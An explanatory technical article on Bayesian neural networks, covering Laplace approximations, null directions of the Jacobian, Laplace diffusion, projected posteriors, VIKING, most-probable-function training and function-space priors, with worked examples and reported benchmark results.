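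The full posterior of a large network is too complicated to compute. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian centred on θ̂, whose width comes from the curvature at the peak. With the Gauss-Newton matrix as the curvature of the data term, the covariance is

Σ = (JᵀHJ + αI)⁻¹.

For outputs with independent Gaussian noise of variance τ², H is the identity divided by τ². Along an eigenvector of JᵀHJ with eigenvalue λ, the variance is 1/(λ + α). In the kernel, λ = 0, so the variance is 1/α. Roy and colleagues point out that this variance comes entirely from the prior. More data can shrink the variance in other directions, but a direction in the kernel keeps its variance until a new input removes it from the kernel.

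The kernel part of a random sample can be very long, because its mean squared length is the nullity divided by α. Under the prior, the mean squared length of the whole weight vector is p/α. If most directions are null, a sample therefore lies about as far from the trained weights as a typical draw from the prior lies from zero.

### Why a cruder model gives better predictions

Sampled Laplace draws weights from this Gaussian, runs the network with each draw and averages the predictions. It works badly. Roy and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 15.7% for a digit classifier with 44,000 parameters. Linearized Laplace uses the same Gaussian but replaces the network with its first-order approximation, f(θ̂) + J(θ − θ̂). Although this adds a second approximation, it raised the accuracy to 93.0%.

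To explain this, the researchers write each sample as the sum of θ̂, a component in the kernel of J, and a component perpendicular to the kernel. The kernel component doesn't change the linearized network's outputs on the training inputs, because J maps it to zero. It leaves the real network's outputs on those inputs nearly unchanged only while the step is short, because the fibre curves away from the straight line.

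The network f(x) = w₁·ReLU(w₂x) shows how large the error can be. This calculation treats (2, 3) as the trained weights, with one training input x = 1 and noise of variance 1, and ignores the prior's pull towards weights of equal size. The variance is 1/(13 + α) along (3, 2) and 1/α along the null direction (2, −3). A step of length s in the null direction changes the network's actual output from 6 to 6(1 − s²/13), as long as w₂ stays positive. The table shows a step of one standard deviation.

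| α | Length of step | Linearized output | Real output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 6 | 5.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 5.54 |
| 0.1 | 3.16 | 6 | 1.38 |

Observing the same input 100 times would raise the eigenvalue from 13 to 1,300 but leave the last column unchanged. The result also depends on which of several equivalent networks training found. At (6, 1), which computes the same function, the step for α = 0.1 gives 4.38 instead of 1.38.

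### Testing the explanation

Roy and colleagues separated the two components in a small network fitted to a sine curve. When they ran the real network with weights sampled from the kernel component alone, its predictions varied widely at the training points.

They also varied the size of the kernel in a small digit classifier by keeping the trained weights fixed and computing the Gauss-Newton matrix from different numbers of training images. With more images, the rank rose, the kernel shrank and the samples fitted the training data better. This is consistent with the explanation, but the smaller kernel may not be the only cause of the better fit, because extra images also raise the nonzero eigenvalues and so shrink the variance outside the kernel.

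Their remedy, Laplace diffusion, is a random walk that starts at θ̂ and takes many small steps. Before each step, it recomputes the eigenvectors of the Gauss-Newton matrix, and it then moves only along those with nonzero eigenvalues. It therefore avoids the kernel at its current position, not just at θ̂. The method then makes predictions with the real network. The table gives test accuracies in percent.

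| Dataset | Trained network | Sampled Laplace | Linearized Laplace | Laplace diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 98.8 | 15.7 | 93.0 | 98.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 90.4 | 9.8 | 86.2 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 91.3 | 71.7 | 86.3 | 88.9 |

(Another table in the paper gives 90.5% for diffusion on CIFAR-10.) Sampled Laplace did less badly on CIFAR-10 because it needed a large α there, which keeps all samples close to the trained weights.

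The diffusion avoids most of the damage, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from dropping the kernel component and how much from following the curvature. Testing a single long step outside the kernel on the real network would have separated the two effects. The sampler also keeps only the eigenvectors that a few thousand Lanczos steps can find, so it probably leaves out many near-null directions as well as the null ones.

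The diffusion also didn't make the uncertainty much more useful than the trained network's own confidence. A common test measures the probability that a method is less certain about a random unfamiliar image than about a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. For a digit classifier shown images of clothing, the diffusion scored 0.911, linearized Laplace 0.715 and the trained network's confidence 0.907. For the CIFAR-10 classifier shown images of house numbers, the diffusion scored 0.862 and the trained network's confidence 0.878.

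### Sampling only inside the kernel

Laplace diffusion discards the whole kernel, including directions that change the output on inputs outside the training set. Those directions are exactly what the data failed to determine. Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024), in *Bayes without Underfitting*, do the opposite and sample only within the kernel:

q(θ) = Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance P/α,

where P is the projection onto the kernel of J. In the linearized network, every sample gives the same predictions on the training inputs as θ̂. At a new input x with one output, the variance is ‖PJ(x)ᵀ‖²/α. It is positive exactly when the gradient at x is not a linear combination of the training gradients, which means that adding x to the training set would raise the rank.

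The projected posterior is the limit of linearized Laplace as the noise level τ approaches zero. In that limit, the variance 1/(σ²/τ² + α) along a direction with singular value σ approaches zero if σ is positive and stays at 1/α if σ is zero. The projected posterior therefore includes only the uncertainty that would remain with perfect measurements, while linearized Laplace also includes the errors that noisy targets cause in the fitted weights.

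The seven-parameter network f(x) = ReLU(2x − 5) + ReLU(−x + 4) + 1 makes the difference visible. Suppose the training inputs are 1 and 2, α is 1 and the noise has standard deviation 0.1. The predictions of the linearized network then have these standard deviations:

| Input | Projected posterior | Linearized Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| −10 | 0 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| 5 | 7.20 | 7.20 |

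At 3 and 5 the first neuron is active, and the training data contain no information about it, so the methods agree. At −10 the network continues the straight line through the two training points. This input is the furthest in the table from the data, yet the projected posterior assigns no uncertainty to the extrapolation, so distance from the training data does not by itself create uncertainty in the kernel.

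Near-null directions are a problem for this method. If a direction's eigenvalue λ is much smaller than α, linearized Laplace gives it a variance close to 1/α, but the projection gives it zero. Miani and colleagues show that the two covariance matrices differ by at most 1/(λ_min + α), where λ_min is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. If λ_min is much smaller than α, this bound is almost as large as the variance 1/α.

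The guarantee on training predictions is exact only for the linearized network, and samples can lie far from θ̂. Miani and colleagues choose the α that maximizes the approximate probability of the training data, which is α = rank(J)/‖θ̂‖². (The paper gives the reciprocal, apparently by mistake.) With this α, a typical sample is further from θ̂ than θ̂ is from zero whenever more than half of all directions are null.

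### Alternating projections

Computing P directly requires solving equations with JJᵀ, which has nk rows. For 60,000 images with ten outputs each, this matrix would have 600,000 rows and take up 1.4 terabytes in single precision. Miani and colleagues avoid it by using the fact that the kernel for the whole training set is the intersection of the kernels for its batches:

1. Draw a random vector in weight space.
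2. Project it onto the kernel for one batch, which needs only a small matrix.
3. Project the result onto the kernel for the next batch, and continue through the data.
4. Repeat the whole pass until the vector almost stops changing.

Each projection can undo part of an earlier one, but by a theorem of John von Neumann, the sequence converges to the projection onto the intersection. The speed of convergence depends on the angles between the batches' gradients. In the seven-parameter network, the gradients at inputs 1 and 2 are similar, and after the first pass each further pass leaves 83% of the error. With inputs 1 and 5, whose gradients are almost perpendicular, each pass leaves less than 0.2%. For networks with many more parameters than training outputs, t passes take about as much computation as t epochs of training.

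The projected posterior matched the trained network's test accuracy on four image datasets. It mainly helped to recognize unfamiliar images. For a clothing classifier shown digits, the score rose from 0.714 with the trained network's confidence to 0.861 with the projected posterior. For a digit classifier shown clothing, the score hardly changed, from 0.924 to 0.926.

In a harder test, Miani and colleagues trained a network with 4 million parameters on photographs of faces and held out three groups. The projected posterior scored 0.81 for bald people, 0.75 for people with glasses and 0.66 for people with moustaches. Linearized Laplace, which they approximated with the Lanczos method, scored 0.80, 0.74 and 0.64. We would expect scores this close if most of the uncertainty on these images comes from the kernel, as it did at inputs 3 and 5 in the small example.

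For models with many outputs, the researchers replace the k output gradients of each example with the single gradient of its loss. The resulting null space contains the kernel of J but is usually larger, so moving within it preserves each example's loss to first order but not necessarily its individual outputs. On CIFAR-10, this weaker condition lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 85.5%. On an ImageNet classifier, accuracy fell from 72.6% to 71.6%, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.136 to 0.107.

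### Learning the variance along null directions

Sampled Laplace lets the prior set the variance in the kernel, and the projected posterior sets the variance outside it to zero. Fadel, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *VIKING*, learn both from the data. Their covariance is

σ²_ker·P + σ²_im·(I − P),

where P now projects onto the null space of the per-example loss gradients. During training, they adjust the mean weights and the two variances together. The objective rewards samples that fit the data and penalizes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the posterior has moved from the prior. Since the samples go through the real network, a kernel variance that pushes them too far off the fibre lowers the objective.

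The null space rotates whenever the mean weights change, and running a full set of alternating projections at every training step would take too much computation. Fadel and colleagues instead keep the previous projected sample, mix in some fresh noise and project the mixture onto the null space for the current batch, so old projections gradually lose their influence. Without the fresh noise, a small classifier quickly reached the highest training accuracy but generalized worse.

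The method was more accurate than ordinary training on all five datasets. Accuracy rose from 94.7% to 96.0% on photographs of house numbers, from 82.4% to 87.7% on CIFAR-10, and from 85.2% to 88.7% for a network with 21.7 million parameters on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On house numbers and CIFAR-10, the gap between confidence and accuracy also shrank by almost half. But the CIFAR-10 baseline was weak. An ordinary small network reached 89.4% in experiments by Miani and colleagues, so some of the gain may come from how the baseline was trained. Each update also needs several extra backward passes for the projection.

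### The most probable weights and the most probable function

Redundancy also complicates the choice of a single best network. Suppose a model is f(x) = eʷx and w has a standard normal prior. The most probable weight is w = 0, which gives a slope of 1, but the density of the slope peaks at 1/e, or about 0.37. The peaks differ because density measures probability per unit of length, and the exponential squeezes all negative weights into slopes between 0 and 1, which raises the density there.

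Kristiadi and colleagues describe a way to keep the peak at the same network in any coordinates. They divide the density by √det G, where G is the matrix that defines lengths in weight space, and transform G along with the coordinates. The peak's location still depends on the choice of G. It stays at a slope of 1 if length is ordinary distance in w, but moves to a slope of 1/e if length is measured by output change, with G = JᵀJ.

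Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, turn the version based on output change into a training objective. They maximize

log-likelihood + log prior − ½·log det(JᵀJ),

with JᵀJ averaged over a chosen distribution of inputs. The extra term favours functions whose outputs respond weakly to weight changes. If JᵀJ is singular, its determinant is zero and the objective is infinite, however badly the network fits the data. Qiu and colleagues prove that symmetries force such points to exist. For example, swapping two identical neurons leaves the weights unchanged, and JᵀJ is singular there. In ReLU networks the problem is worse, because rescaling makes JᵀJ singular at every parameter vector.

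The formula assumes that only one set of weights gives each function, but accounting for all the sets that give the same function does not always help. For f(x) = w₁w₂x with standard normal weights, the exact density of the slope w₁w₂ is infinite at zero, so zero remains the "most probable" slope after any number of noisy measurements.

Adding a small multiple ε of the identity to JᵀJ keeps the objective finite. For large networks, Qiu and colleagues make ε much larger than all the eigenvalues of JᵀJ, which reduces the extra term to a penalty on the sum of the eigenvalues. They estimate this sum without computing J by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the outputs change.

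Choosing the most probable function instead of the most probable weights brought modest benefits. Test error fell on seven of eight small regression datasets. For an ImageNet model adapted to CIFAR-10, accuracy rose only from 96.3% to 96.4%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 2.6% to 2.1%. In a synthetic problem with a correct prior, the most probable function generalized better than the most probable weights, but it underfitted badly when the assumed noise was ten times too high. The researchers conclude that the distinction matters most when there is a good reason for the prior.

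### Priors placed directly on functions

Priors on individual weights are hard to justify because single weights have no clear meaning. It is easier to state beliefs about the function, such as how smooth or periodic it should be. The standard tool for this is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian.

One option is to tune a network's weight prior until networks sampled from it resemble draws from the process. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) reports that also learning the activation function improves the match considerably.

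Another option is to measure the KL divergence between distributions over functions instead of weights. *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* (2020) shows that this divergence is never larger than the one between weights when the prior and posterior use the same architecture. If two weight distributions differ only in where they place networks along their fibres, the function-space divergence between them is zero.

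However, the divergence is often infinite when the prior is a Gaussian process. A network can represent only a small part of function space, and *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), which compares functions on finite sets of inputs, notes that the divergence is infinite if the prior gives this part zero probability. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the divergence finite by deriving both distributions from the same network, but this brings back the prior on weights. *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (2024) uses a regularized divergence instead.

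Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues (2024) use the Laplace approximation in *FSP-Laplace*. An infinite-dimensional function space has no ordinary probability density, so they define the most probable function by comparing the probabilities of small balls around different functions as the balls shrink. In practice, they train the network with a penalty for departing from the Gaussian process at chosen context points.

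Cinquin and colleagues cannot turn this objective directly into a distribution over weights, because continuous symmetries can make its total probability infinite. In the two-weight network, the objective is constant along the infinitely long curve w₁w₂ = 6. They therefore linearize the network and give the null space zero variance. Unlike Laplace diffusion, which discards every direction that the training data leave undetermined, this method keeps variance in directions that change the output away from the training inputs, because its null space also depends on the functions' behaviour there. The Gaussian process determines the size of that variance.

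According to the paper, the method improves results when there is a lot of prior knowledge, as in many scientific problems, and is competitive on standard tasks. Its penalty depends on the network's outputs only at the context points, so the user must choose points that cover the regions where the prior should matter.
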